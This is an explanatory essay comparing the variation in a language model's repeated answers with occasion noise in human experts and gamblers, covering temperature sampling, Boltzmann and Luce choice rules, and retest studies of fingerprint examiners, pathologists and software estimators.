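# Run-to-run variation in language model answers compared with human decision noise

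## Repeated answers, human noise and the error term in goal inference

A language model asked the same question twice may give answers that differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in substance. People also vary: a doctor who reads the same X-ray twice, some weeks apart, will sometimes reach a different diagnosis the second time. Psychologists have studied this variation in people since at least the 1920s, while measurements on language models go back only a few years.

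The comparison between model variation and human decision noise matters in practice for goal inference, which is working out what an agent wants from what it chooses. Agents don't always choose their best option, so a method that infers goals from choices needs an error model, an assumption about how often, and in what pattern, they choose something else. The usual error model treats such choices as a specific kind of random error. If an agent's variation has a different structure, the method will still return a goal, but it may be the wrong one.

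The unit of comparison for the model is a run, which is one answer to a prompt (the text the model receives) with nothing carried over from earlier answers.

### How a language model draws an answer

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

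$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It then computes new scores for the longer text and picks again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end.

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer picks. Low values sharpen the probabilities and high values flatten them. Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", and "yes" scores 0.85 higher. The program draws "yes" 70% of the time at $T=1$, 85% at $T=0.5$ and 60% at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token takes all the probability and the program picks it every time, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then give the same answer, apart from the effects of small numerical differences in the hardware. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reports roughly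 this pattern in two GPT models and two sizes of LLaMA-2, whose repeated probability estimates tended to be more consistent at lower temperatures.

The formula applies to tokens, though, and an answer often comes at the end of a long text. The probability that a run ends in "yes" is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in "yes", and each of those probabilities is a product of many token probabilities. So the randomness may enter well before the verdict. Suppose 70% of runs open with a paragraph in favour of a plan, 30% open with a paragraph against it, and the verdict always agrees with the opening. The verdict then splits 70/30 across runs, even though almost no randomness remains when the program draws the verdict itself.

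### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The best-known vocabulary for human variation comes from *Noise* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who define noise as "unwanted variability in judgments". In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein explain three kinds of noise using two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. Level noise occurs when one judge is tougher on average. Pattern noise occurs when the judges rank the ten cases differently, for example because a generally lenient judge is hard on repeat offenders. Occasion noise occurs when a judge sentences the same defendant differently on a tired day and a rested one.

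A small equation keeps the parts separate. Write the sentence that judge $j$ gives in case $c$ on occasion $t$ as

$$y_{jct} = m_c + l_j + s_{jc} + o_{jct}$$

Here $m_c$ is the average sentence for the case across all judges and occasions, $l_j$ is the judge's general severity, $s_{jc}$ is the judge's lasting extra severity or leniency on this case, and $o_{jct}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Level noise is the spread of $l$. The book calls the spread of $s$ and $o$ together pattern noise, and the spread of $s$ alone stable pattern noise. If the parts are uncorrelated, the squares of their spreads add up. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², and *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) gives pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion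 noise².

When a language model is the judge, repeated runs use the same model and prompt, so $m_c$, $l_j$ and $s_{jc}$ are fixed and only the occasion noise $o_{jct}$ can vary. Occasion noise is therefore the only human quantity to compare with run-to-run variation. Level noise also has a counterpart, but measuring it requires comparing different models, and it would remain even if every model decoded greedily.

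Stable pattern noise is easy to confuse with occasion noise. In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) describe a doctor who, after once missing a serious diagnosis in a farmer, always sends farmers with chest pain for an angiogram. The same doctor tells another patient that he has a muscle strain because the clinic is running late. The habit with farmers is stable pattern noise, and the rushed diagnosis is occasion noise. Elsewhere in the running text, however, the review describes pattern noise as a single professional's variability, which includes both kinds. A comparison that used this definition to measure human randomness would overstate it.

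Most of the striking numbers in the book are no use here either. The 3.5-year difference that Sibony and Sunstein report between two randomly chosen judges, for instance, combines all the parts of noise. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman said that he and his co-authors were mainly interested in variability across individuals, and he called the within-person kind "very confusing". Usage also differs between fields. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues reserve the word "noise" for variability within one individual who repeatedly faces very similar choices, and they distinguish it from learning.

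Doherty and colleagues object to calling stable differences between judges "noise". Their research tradition uses the term "judgment policy" for what the book calls stable pattern noise, and they point out that such a policy reflects the judge's goals, values, training and experience and may underlie an honest difference of opinion. Their objection is right for goal inference, which aims to recover an agent's lasting leanings, so only occasion noise belongs in the error term. They estimate occasion noise by fitting a regression of a person's judgments on the features of the cases and taking the variance it leaves unexplained. This can overstate the noise, because a person who combines the features in a stable but complicated way that the regression misses will look inconsistent. Showing the person the same case twice avoids this problem.

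Even occasion noise, which takes the same place in the equation as variation between repeated runs, has different causes. Fatigue, hunger and time pressure affect a person's judgment, and a person may remember an earlier answer and repeat it. Each run of a model starts from the same fixed program and the same text, and its variation comes mostly from the random draw of tokens. Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. That description fits a scoring formula but not a language model at a temperature above zero, which samples its tokens at random.

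Kahneman's interview also includes an equation for how noise affects accuracy: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error. With a bias of 3 and a noise of 4, the mean squared error is 25. Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the noise from 4 to 1 and the mean squared error to 10. Further averaging can't bring the mean squared error below 9, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

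### The Boltzmann choice rule

Suppose each option $i$ has a utility $u_i$, a number for how much the agent values it. The Boltzmann choice rule gives the probability of choosing $i$ as

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(b\,u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(b\,u_j)}$$

and for a choice between two options A and B this reduces to

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-b(u_A-u_B))}$$

The rationality constant is $b$. When $b$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when $b$ is large, it almost always takes the best option. The name "Boltzmann rationality" comes from physics, where the same formula describes how often a system is in each of its energy states.

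The rule goes back, as a theory of choice, to the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived it from an axiom about choice probabilities in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). The axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. It also implies that each option has a positive strength $v_i$, and that the agent chooses it with probability $v_i$ divided by the sum of the strengths of all available options. Setting $v_i = \exp(b\,u_i)$ gives the Boltzmann form. The axiom can give implausible predictions when some options are near-duplicates. If a person who likes coffee and tea equally is offered one cup of each, the probability of choosing coffee is one half, but adding a second, identical cup of coffee raises it to two thirds. Experiments that offer only two options avoid this problem.

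Luce's axiom does not include mental noise, but it is closely related to an older theory that does. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value, that a random, normally distributed disturbance shifts this value at each comparison, and that the person chooses the option with the highest resulting value. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reviews a proof by Holman and Marley that Thurstone's model produces exactly Luce's rule if the disturbances are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, which is lopsided, instead of the normal.

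In the proof, each option has an alarm clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed waiting time, at an average rate of $v_i$, and the agent takes the option whose clock rings first. By a standard result on exponential waiting times, the chance that clock $i$ rings first is $v_i$ divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's rule. Minus the logarithm of each waiting time equals $b\,u_i$ plus an independent disturbance with the double exponential distribution, so the clock that rings first has the largest total. Yellott showed that once the experiment includes choices among three options as well as pairs, no other distribution of independent disturbances in Thurstone's model gives Luce's rule. For pairs alone, the normal distribution gives almost the same predictions, so the exact shape matters little.

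The Luce choice rule is now used nearly everywhere people model choices. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes it, and that game theorists and neuroscientists also use it. Goal inference applies the rule in reverse, using observed choices to infer which utilities would make them likely.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum did this in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), a study of how people guess the goal of a figure moving through a simple maze. Their model computes the value of every possible next step for each possible goal and assumes that the figure picks steps by the Boltzmann rule. It then uses Bayes' theorem to turn an observed path into probabilities for the goals. Brian Ziebart and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), applied the exponential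 form to whole routes, using data from taxi drivers. They looked for route probabilities that match the drivers' average behaviour on features such as road type and are otherwise as spread out as possible. In the simplest case, each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, with $b$ absorbed into the scale of the reward.

Developers of language models use the two-option version of the Boltzmann rule in reward models. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for pairs with $b$ set to 1. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that the same model underlies both this kind of training and much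 of the evaluation in which one language model judges the answers of others.

The softmax that draws tokens is also the same formula, with $1/T$ in place of $b$ and token scores in place of utilities. This does not imply that a language model is a Boltzmann chooser. A token's score reflects how well the token continues the text, including its wording, its layout and the order in which the prompt lists the options. The formula does not require that score to track the value of the option the token stands for. A verdict at the end of a long answer also results from many draws.

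### Five properties of the assumed error

Goal-inference methods that use the Boltzmann rule usually treat error as having five properties. Some come from the formula and others from how people apply it, and an agent's errors can have any one of them without the rest.

Independence means that, once the utilities are fixed, the error in each choice is unrelated to the errors in the others. A method can then multiply the probabilities of separate choices. Suppose an observer thinks a walker is equally likely to be heading for a café or a library, and a step towards the café has a probability of 0.7 if the café is the goal and 0.3 if the library is. One such step raises the probability of the café to 70%, and three in a row raise it to 93%, because the odds multiply. But if the walker made a single noisy decision at the start and kept to it, the second and third steps add no information, and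 the probability should stay at 70%. Human errors are correlated over time, and Sanborn and colleagues review evidence that these correlations are long-range. Separate runs of a model are independent almost by construction, but the same isn't true of successive steps within one run or successive answers in one conversation.

Because the error rate depends on the value gap, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. When $b$ times the gap is 0, each option is chosen half the time. The better option is chosen 88% of the time when the product is 2, and 98% of the time when it is 4. Some errors don't depend on the gap. People are as likely to press the wrong key by accident when the stakes are large as when they are small, so psychologists who model choices often add a constant rate of slips.

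If an agent has one stable ranking, its utilities stay fixed while the noise varies from run to run. This implies a testable property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two, because the utility gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Boltzmann rule predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. A true rate of 55% for A over C would rule out every set of fixed scores with independent, identically distributed noise of any shape. Contradictions in a handful of answers are much weaker evidence. An option that truly wins 60% of comparisons will lose the majority in ten runs about one time in six, so an agent with a stable ranking can appear to have circular preferences by chance.

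Insensitivity to irrelevant features means that the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the question do not affect the choice, because only utilities enter the formula. Violations of this condition can look like randomness. If a model always picks the option listed first, its choices will split 50/50 over prompts that list the options in both orders, just as an indifferent agent's would. Chawla and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels, and also ran their tests within a single order and wording. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) shows how much decisions can change without random sampling. In that study, language models had to choose the better of two options. The models run locally decoded greedily, so any change in their decisions had to come from a change in the text. When the researchers scattered informal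 fillers through the text at a realistic rate, a Llama model changed about 12% of its decisions. A GPT model changed about 2% under any single type of disturbance.

A constant degree of rationality means that one value of $b$ holds for every question. Within a single set of choices, this assumption always holds, because doubling $b$ and halving all the utilities leaves every probability unchanged. It can be false when something outside the choices fixes the scale of the utilities, as sums of money may, or when a method pools easy and hard questions. A wrong value of $b$ mostly distorts confidence. In the café example, doubling $b$ raises the observer's belief after three steps from 93% to over 99% on the same evidence.

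### Measuring the spread of repeated answers

If a question has two options and $b$ times the utility gap is 0.85, the rule predicts a 70/30 split over many runs. Researchers report such a split in several ways, and the resulting numbers are not interchangeable.

The agreement rate is the probability that two runs give the same answer. Both runs say A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes 0.58. The departure rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common answer, here 30%. Answer entropy measures how widely the answers spread, in units called nats:

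$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

It is zero when all runs agree, and with two options it cannot exceed 0.69.

| Split | $b$ × gap | Agreement rate | Departure rate | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 40% | 0.67 |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 30% | 0.61 |
| 80/20 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 10% | 0.33 |
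| 99/1 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1% | 0.06 |

Studies of people usually ask each question twice and count reversals, so the reversal rate is one minus the agreement rate. An agent that gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time will reverse itself 42% of the time but depart from its usual answer only 30% of the time. Comparing a human reversal rate with a model's departure rate therefore makes the human look noisier even when both split their answers the same way.

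The measures are less closely related when there are more than two options. If the answers split 70/15/15 instead of 70/30, the departure rate is still 30%, but the agreement rate drops to 0.54 and the entropy rises to 0.82. Averaging over many questions loses even more information. A mean agreement rate of 0.58 could come from an agent that splits 70/30 on every question, or from one that always gives the same answer on 16% of the questions and splits 50/50 on the rest.

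Repeating one question, however many times, cannot test the Boltzmann rule, because any split between two options fits some value of $b$ times the utility gap. An agent that picks A in 70 of 100 runs might be making a noisy comparison of two fixed utilities. It might also follow a firm ranking with A on top in 70% of runs and an equally firm one with B on top in the other 30%, or always prefer A but answer at random 60% of the time. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the size of the gap, the order of the options or the subject of the question, or compare A and B with a third option.

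## Experts judging the same case twice

To measure occasion noise, an experimenter has to give the same person the same case again, usually without telling them. *Pathology review in cancer research* explains that single readings show how much pathologists disagree with each other, but not how much of that disagreement comes from individuals who would contradict themselves on a second reading. None of the medical studies that Dlugos and colleagues reviewed discussed noise directly. Researchers write instead about repeatability, test-retest reliability or intraobserver agreement.

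### Fingerprints and skin biopsies

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with a print from a known person. They can decide that the same finger made both ("individualization"), that different fingers did ("exclusion"), or that the comparison is inconclusive. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. The researchers gave each examiner 25 pairs of prints that he or she had already judged, without mentioning that they were repeats.

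The examiners repeated 89% of their individualizations and 90% of their exclusions. They rarely switched from one to the other, and most changes in the study were between a conclusion and a finding that the prints held too little information for one. In a random sample of pairs from the same finger, examiners made 265 individualizations on the first test. On the retest they repeated 236, reached no conclusion on 20 and switched to exclusion on 9.

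The changes also clustered on particular prints. The retest sample included 389 pairs from the same finger. On the first test, setting aside wrong exclusions, examiners had all agreed about whether to individualize 257 of these pairs. On the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on 2 of those 257 pairs and on 44 of the other 132. An error rate that depends on the value gap would produce this pattern, if the gap is the distance between the evidence in the prints and the examiner's threshold for a conclusion. A constant rate of slips would have spread the changes over the easy pairs as well.

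Occasion noise does not explain all the mistakes. On the first test, these examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the same-finger pairs they compared. When they saw 226 of the wrongly excluded pairs again, they repeated the mistake on 30%, and the researchers estimate that a different examiner would have made it on 19%. If wrong exclusions were random slips, equally likely for any examiner on any pair, both figures would be close to 9%. The rate rises from 9% to 19% because some pairs are easier to wrongly exclude, and from 19% to 30% because some examiners consistently make the mistake much more often than others.

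Pathologists who read skin biopsies were much less consistent. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, had 118 US pathologists read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart. The researchers put the slides in a new random order for the second reading and did not tell the pathologists they had seen them before. The researchers sorted diagnoses into five classes, from ordinary moles (class I) to thicker invasive melanomas (class V). The table gives the chance that a second reading fell in the same class as the first.

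| First diagnosis | Second reading by the same pathologist | Reading by a different pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 77% | 71% |
| Class II | 35% | 25% |
| Class III | 60% | 45% |
| Class IV | 63% | 46% |
| Class V | 83% | 77% |
| All | 67% | 55% |

A pathologist who first chose class II, which includes moderately abnormal moles, was more likely to change the diagnosis than to repeat it. Diagnoses rarely moved from one end of the scale to the other. Of 1,506 class I diagnoses, 17 became class V.

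Pathologists disagreed with themselves on 33% of readings and with each other on 45%, so they disagreed with themselves about three-quarters as often as with each other. Ulery and colleagues found a similar ratio, about 70%, for pairs of prints from different fingers. Much of the apparent difference of opinion between two experts would therefore remain if the same expert made both judgments.

### One developer's noise and another's habits

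Estimates in hours show the size of a change more clearly than class labels do. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen collected 60 estimates from each of seven experienced software developers, in three sessions about a month apart. Each developer estimated six of the tasks twice. The higher of the two estimates exceeded the lower by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%, and the correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7. Every developer changed at least one estimate by a factor of two or more.

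Seven people is a small sample, but the paper prints the raw estimates, which makes it possible to split the variation into the parts that the book *Noise* distinguishes. Here are two of the developers on two of the tasks, in hours:

| Developer | Task | First estimate | Second estimate | Average | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 32 | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 16 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
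| 2 | A | 6 | 13 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

Both tasks happen to average 20.25 hours. Developer 1 averages 29.5 hours and Developer 2 averages 11, so each is 9.25 hours from the middle, and the square of that is the level noise, 85.56. If general caution were the only lasting difference, Developer 1 would average 29.5 hours on both tasks. The actual averages, 31 and 28, are each 1.5 hours off, and so are Developer 2's from 11. Squaring 1.5 gives a stable pattern noise of 2.25. Occasion noise is the average of the squared distances in the last column, 40.88. The three add up to the mean squared distance of all eight estimates from the task average:

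$$85.56 + 2.25 + 40.88 = 128.69$$

The difference between how the two developers first judged tasks A and B was mostly occasion noise. In the first estimates, Developer 1 is 26 hours above Developer 2 on task A and only 6 hours above on task B. On their own, these figures would suggest that something about task A particularly worried Developer 1. In the second estimates, the difference is 17 hours on A and 25 on B.

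Eight numbers can't support general conclusions, and one change, from 16 hours to 40, produces most of the occasion noise here. Having only two estimates per task makes occasion noise look too small, because the average of two estimates always lies exactly between them. The usual statistical correction doubles occasion noise to about 82 and lowers each of the other two figures by about 10, which leaves no stable pattern noise.

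Even a large dataset can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise unless some people judge the same case twice. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders, measuring how far each score was from the application's average. Stable reviewer tendencies accounted for 3.1% of the variation in that distance and differences between applications for 24.1%, while 55.2% was residual. The 3.1% is not level noise in the book's sense, because the measure ignores whether a reviewer scored above or below the others. The residual can contain both stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

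### Fatigue, mood and the preceding case

Besides fatigue and time pressure, mood and recent experiences can cause occasion noise, according to a review of Kahneman's book that *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites. Grimstad and Jørgensen mention research in which the weather affected how much weight reviewers of college applications gave to academic attributes. Changes in perception are another cause. Ulery and colleagues cite an experiment in which the number of ridge details that examiners noticed in a print varied from test to retest. These findings don't establish how much each cause contributes, and Grimstad and Jørgensen say that knowledge of the causes is limited.

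For goal inference, it matters how long a cause lasts. An examiner who overlooks a ridge detail in one print may see the next print perfectly well, but a tired examiner is probably still tired when the next print arrives. Suppose a judge's occasion noise has two parts, $h$, which is the same for every case on one day, and $e$, which is new for each case. The correlation between the errors in any two cases that day is

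$$r = \frac{\text{var}(h)}{\text{var}(h)+\text{var}(e)}$$

and if each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ errors from that day has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

With ten sentences and independent errors ($r=0$), the variance of their average falls to a tenth of $\sigma^2$. If half the variance comes from the day ($r=0.5$), it falls only to 0.55 of $\sigma^2$. The ten sentences then give about as much information about the judge's usual severity as two independent ones. A method that multiplied ten probabilities as if the errors were independent could wrongly classify a judge as harsh, with high confidence, because of one bad day.

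Even without a lasting mood, errors in successive judgments may not be independent, because one case can affect how the next is judged. A shocking crime, for example, might make the next one seem mild by comparison and lead the judge to sentence it too lightly. When researchers shuffle the order of cases between readings, as Elmore and colleagues did, any such effect becomes part of the occasion noise they measure.

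The retest studies offer only indirect evidence of how strong these correlations are. Ulery and colleagues also had 900 cases in which an examiner saw the same crime-scene print twice within the first test, typically a week apart. Examiners repeated their decision on whether the print was good enough for an individualization 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. If errors drifted slowly over months, answers a week apart should agree much more often than answers seven months apart, but the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. This comparison can't detect moods that last an afternoon.

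The software estimates are equally hard to interpret on this point. When Grimstad and Jørgensen added up each developer's six estimates, the inconsistency fell from 50% to 36%. Six independent errors of equal size would have reduced it to roughly 20%, but the tasks varied greatly in size and a few large ones dominate the totals, so the difference could arise without correlated errors. The long-range correlations that Sanborn and colleagues review are more direct evidence. Human noise probably does violate the independence assumption, though we can't tell from these retests by how much.

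### Remembering the first answer

People who remember their first answers look more consistent in a retest than they are. *Pathology review in cancer research* recommends removing any marks that would identify a slide and changing the order of the slides. Grimstad and Jørgensen hid their six repeated tasks among 48 that appeared once, and assumed that the developers would not notice the repeats.

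The fingerprint data provide a rough check on the effect of memory. Memories of a particular print should fade over seven months, so if memory produced much of the agreement after a week, agreement should have dropped sharply by then. It dropped by 2.5 percentage points. This may not apply to judges, because fingerprints look much alike and a judge might remember an unusual trial for years.

Waiting longer between judgments also causes a problem, because people learn. A developer who has since discovered that a kind of task takes twice as long as expected should give a higher estimate. Grimstad and Jørgensen do not count such a change as inconsistency, but in a retest it is hard to tell from noise. Retest figures for human noise can therefore be too low because of memory or too high because of learning, while repeated runs of an unchanged model have neither problem.

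### Easy cases and agreement by chance

Agreement rates also depend heavily on which cases the researchers choose. Ulery and colleagues asked examiners to rate the difficulty of each comparison. Examiners repeated 92% of their individualizations on comparisons they had rated medium or easier, and 69% on those they had rated difficult or very difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88% and 70%.

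Elmore and colleagues chose hard cases. Class I made up 10% of their slides but 83% of the diagnoses at a large US health plan. If the first diagnoses in the study had followed the health plan's proportions, the overall rate of 67% would have risen to 72%. Even that is probably too low for ordinary practice, because about two-thirds of the first-round class I diagnoses were of slides that an expert panel had put in a higher class. Those diagnoses are presumably less stable than diagnoses of ordinary moles.

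The share of decisions that experts repeat also depends on the number of possible answers. When Ulery and colleagues sorted examiners' decisions about the quality of a print into two categories, examiners repeated 89.7% of them, compared with 84.6% when the same decisions were sorted into three.

Some agreement would occur even if the second answer had nothing to do with the first. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

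$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the person uses each answer. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course scored 15 tumour samples on two days for a protein called PD-L1. They agreed with themselves 95.9% of the time on whether a sample passed a 1% cut-off and 91.4% of the time for a 50% cut-off. About 80% of the scores were above the lower cut-off, so chance alone would have produced 68% agreement there, compared with about 50% at the higher one. The kappas are 0.87 and 0.83, closer together than the raw rates suggest. Both are far above the average of 0.57 for the skin biopsies, but the tasks are too different for the gap to mean that these pathologists were steadier people.

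Better-than-chance agreement is weak evidence that experts are consistent, and forensic scientists have argued over what it proves. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) examines a study in which most firearms examiners agreed with their own earlier conclusions more often than chance would predict. The original report took this as a sign of satisfactory repeatability, while the re-analysis calls the repeatability "at best mediocre". Suppose an examiner picks "inconclusive" 80% of the time and one other answer 20% of the time, at random on both occasions. The two answers would match 68% of the time, so 75% agreement would be better than chance even though a quarter of the conclusions changed.

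Another common statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that it rises when the cases differ more. The same reviewers with the same noise would therefore look more reliable on a mixed pile of applications than on a shortlist of good ones.

The simplest way to compare people with models fairly is to give both the same cases and the same possible answers. Where that isn't possible, a statistical model can try to separate the difficulty of the cases from the skill of the judge. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) does this for fingerprint examiners with the Rasch model, in which examiner $j$ gets case $c$ right with probability

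$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_j - d_c))}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the examiner's proficiency and $d_c$ is the difficulty of the case. The curve is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with proficiency minus difficulty in place of $b$ times the utility gap. It makes it possible to compare examiners who judged different prints, but only on the assumption that a print which is hard for one examiner is hard for all of them. That is a reasonable assumption for people with similar training, and a much riskier one for a person and a language model.

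## People choosing repeatedly between the same gambles

Someone who accepts a bet and later refuses the same bet may not have made a mistake, because whether it is worth taking depends on what that person wants, whereas a fingerprint examiner who gives opposite answers about the same two prints must have been wrong at least once. Experiments with gambles therefore test the error model of goal inference more directly than retests of experts do. Economists and psychologists also used these experiments to develop the main rivals to the Boltzmann choice rule.

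### Betting on poker dice

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, tried to measure how much people value money by offering them the same small bets many times. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the participants were ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, and each began every session with a dollar. The experimenters showed them a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and told them the odds of beating it with a roll of five dice. Participants could refuse the bet, or accept it and win a prize of between 2.5 cents and $5.07 if they beat the hand and lose five cents if they didn't.

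Under expected utility theory, people choose the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Each person should then have a threshold prize for each hand, refusing every smaller prize and accepting every larger one. Mosteller and Nogee instead found that people accepted more and more often as the prize grew. According to Sanborn and colleagues' summary of the result, choices were least consistent when accepting and refusing had similar expected values.

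The gradual rise gave the experimenters a way to define indifference. They borrowed Thurstone's idea that comparisons fluctuate, and counted a person as indifferent at the prize he accepted half the time. Set the utility of refusing at 0 and the utility of losing five cents at −1. If $p$ is the probability of winning and $M$ is the prize that a person accepts half the time, then

$$p\,u(M) - (1-p) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u(M) = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

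With a one-in-three chance of winning, that prize has a utility of 2. Someone who cared only about average winnings would reach this point at 10 cents, so a student who reached it at 12 cents would be somewhat averse to risk.

Mosteller and Nogee used seven hands with different odds to draw a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it. The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets. The predictions were right in general direction but less accurate than the experimenters had hoped.

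Moscati reports an objection to the experiment from the psychologist Ward Edwards, who pointed out that gamblers' own sense of the odds differs from the real odds. The equation above then has two unknowns, the utility and the probability the person has in mind, and one choice isn't enough to work out both. The objection also applies to goal inference, because an observer who is wrong about what someone believes will also be wrong about the value gap, and may mistake a false belief for noise or strange tastes.

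### Asking about the same lotteries again

By the 1990s economists had several theories that competed with expected utility, and they needed an error model to compare them. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people the same 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two separate occasions. They assumed that normally distributed noise affects the value of each gamble. In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Harless and Camerer (1994) compared theories using a method usually associated with a simpler assumption, a constant rate of error.

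When people choose repeatedly between two gambles with similar expected values, they reverse their choice about 25% of the time, according to a literature review that Sanborn and colleagues cite. If every question had the same split, it would be about 85/15, and $b$ times the utility gap would be 1.76.

Some of the reversals come from learning or drifting tastes. People tend to choose safer gambles as an experiment goes on, but Sanborn and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 14% of repeated answers were still inconsistent after allowing for this drift. In another experiment, people were still changing their answers between the 11th and 12th repetitions. *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* reports that noise faded with repetition for some subjects but not for others.

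### Slips, added noise and changing preferences

A constant-slip model assumes that a person always prefers the same gamble but, with some fixed probability $\varepsilon$, picks the other by accident:

$$P(A) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } u_A > u_B \\ \varepsilon & \text{if } u_A < u_B \end{cases}$$

The accident might be a misread number or a wrong key.

The added-noise account is Thurstone's theory with the shape of the noise left open. It is a fixed-score model, because each gamble's score stays the same and only the noise changes from one comparison to the next:

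$$P(A) = F\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $F$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. A cumulative normal curve gives Thurstone's model, and a logistic curve gives the Boltzmann choice rule with $b = 1/\sigma$. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) calls the underlying assumption the Fechner postulate, after the founder of psychophysics, and says Mosteller and Nogee based their experiment on it.

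In the random-preference account, a person draws a whole utility function afresh at each choice and then follows it without error:

$$P(A) = \Pr\big(u(A) > u(B)\big), \qquad u \text{ drawn at random}$$

Someone might feel cautious at one moment and adventurous the next. Their choices would then come from a mixture of rankings, in which each choice follows one ranking of the gambles drawn at random from several consistent ones.

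A pair of gambles from Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015) shows where the three accounts differ. The wide gamble pays 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, an average of 50. The narrow gamble pays 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens with equal probability, an average of 44.5.

Suppose a person chooses the wide gamble 70% of the time. This could reflect a slip rate of 30%, the Boltzmann rule with $b = 0.154$ (if utility is the number of tokens), or tastes that favour the wide gamble 70% of the time. The table gives each account's prediction for how often the person chooses the wide gamble after the experimenter improves it.

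| Choice offered | Gap in average payout | Constant slip | Added noise | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gamble or narrow gamble | 5.5 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wide gamble plus 10 tokens, or narrow gamble | 15.5 | 70% | 92% | 70–100% |
| Wide gamble plus 46 tokens, or narrow gamble | 51.5 | 70% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Wide gamble plus 1 token, or original wide gamble | 1 | 70% | 54% | 100% |

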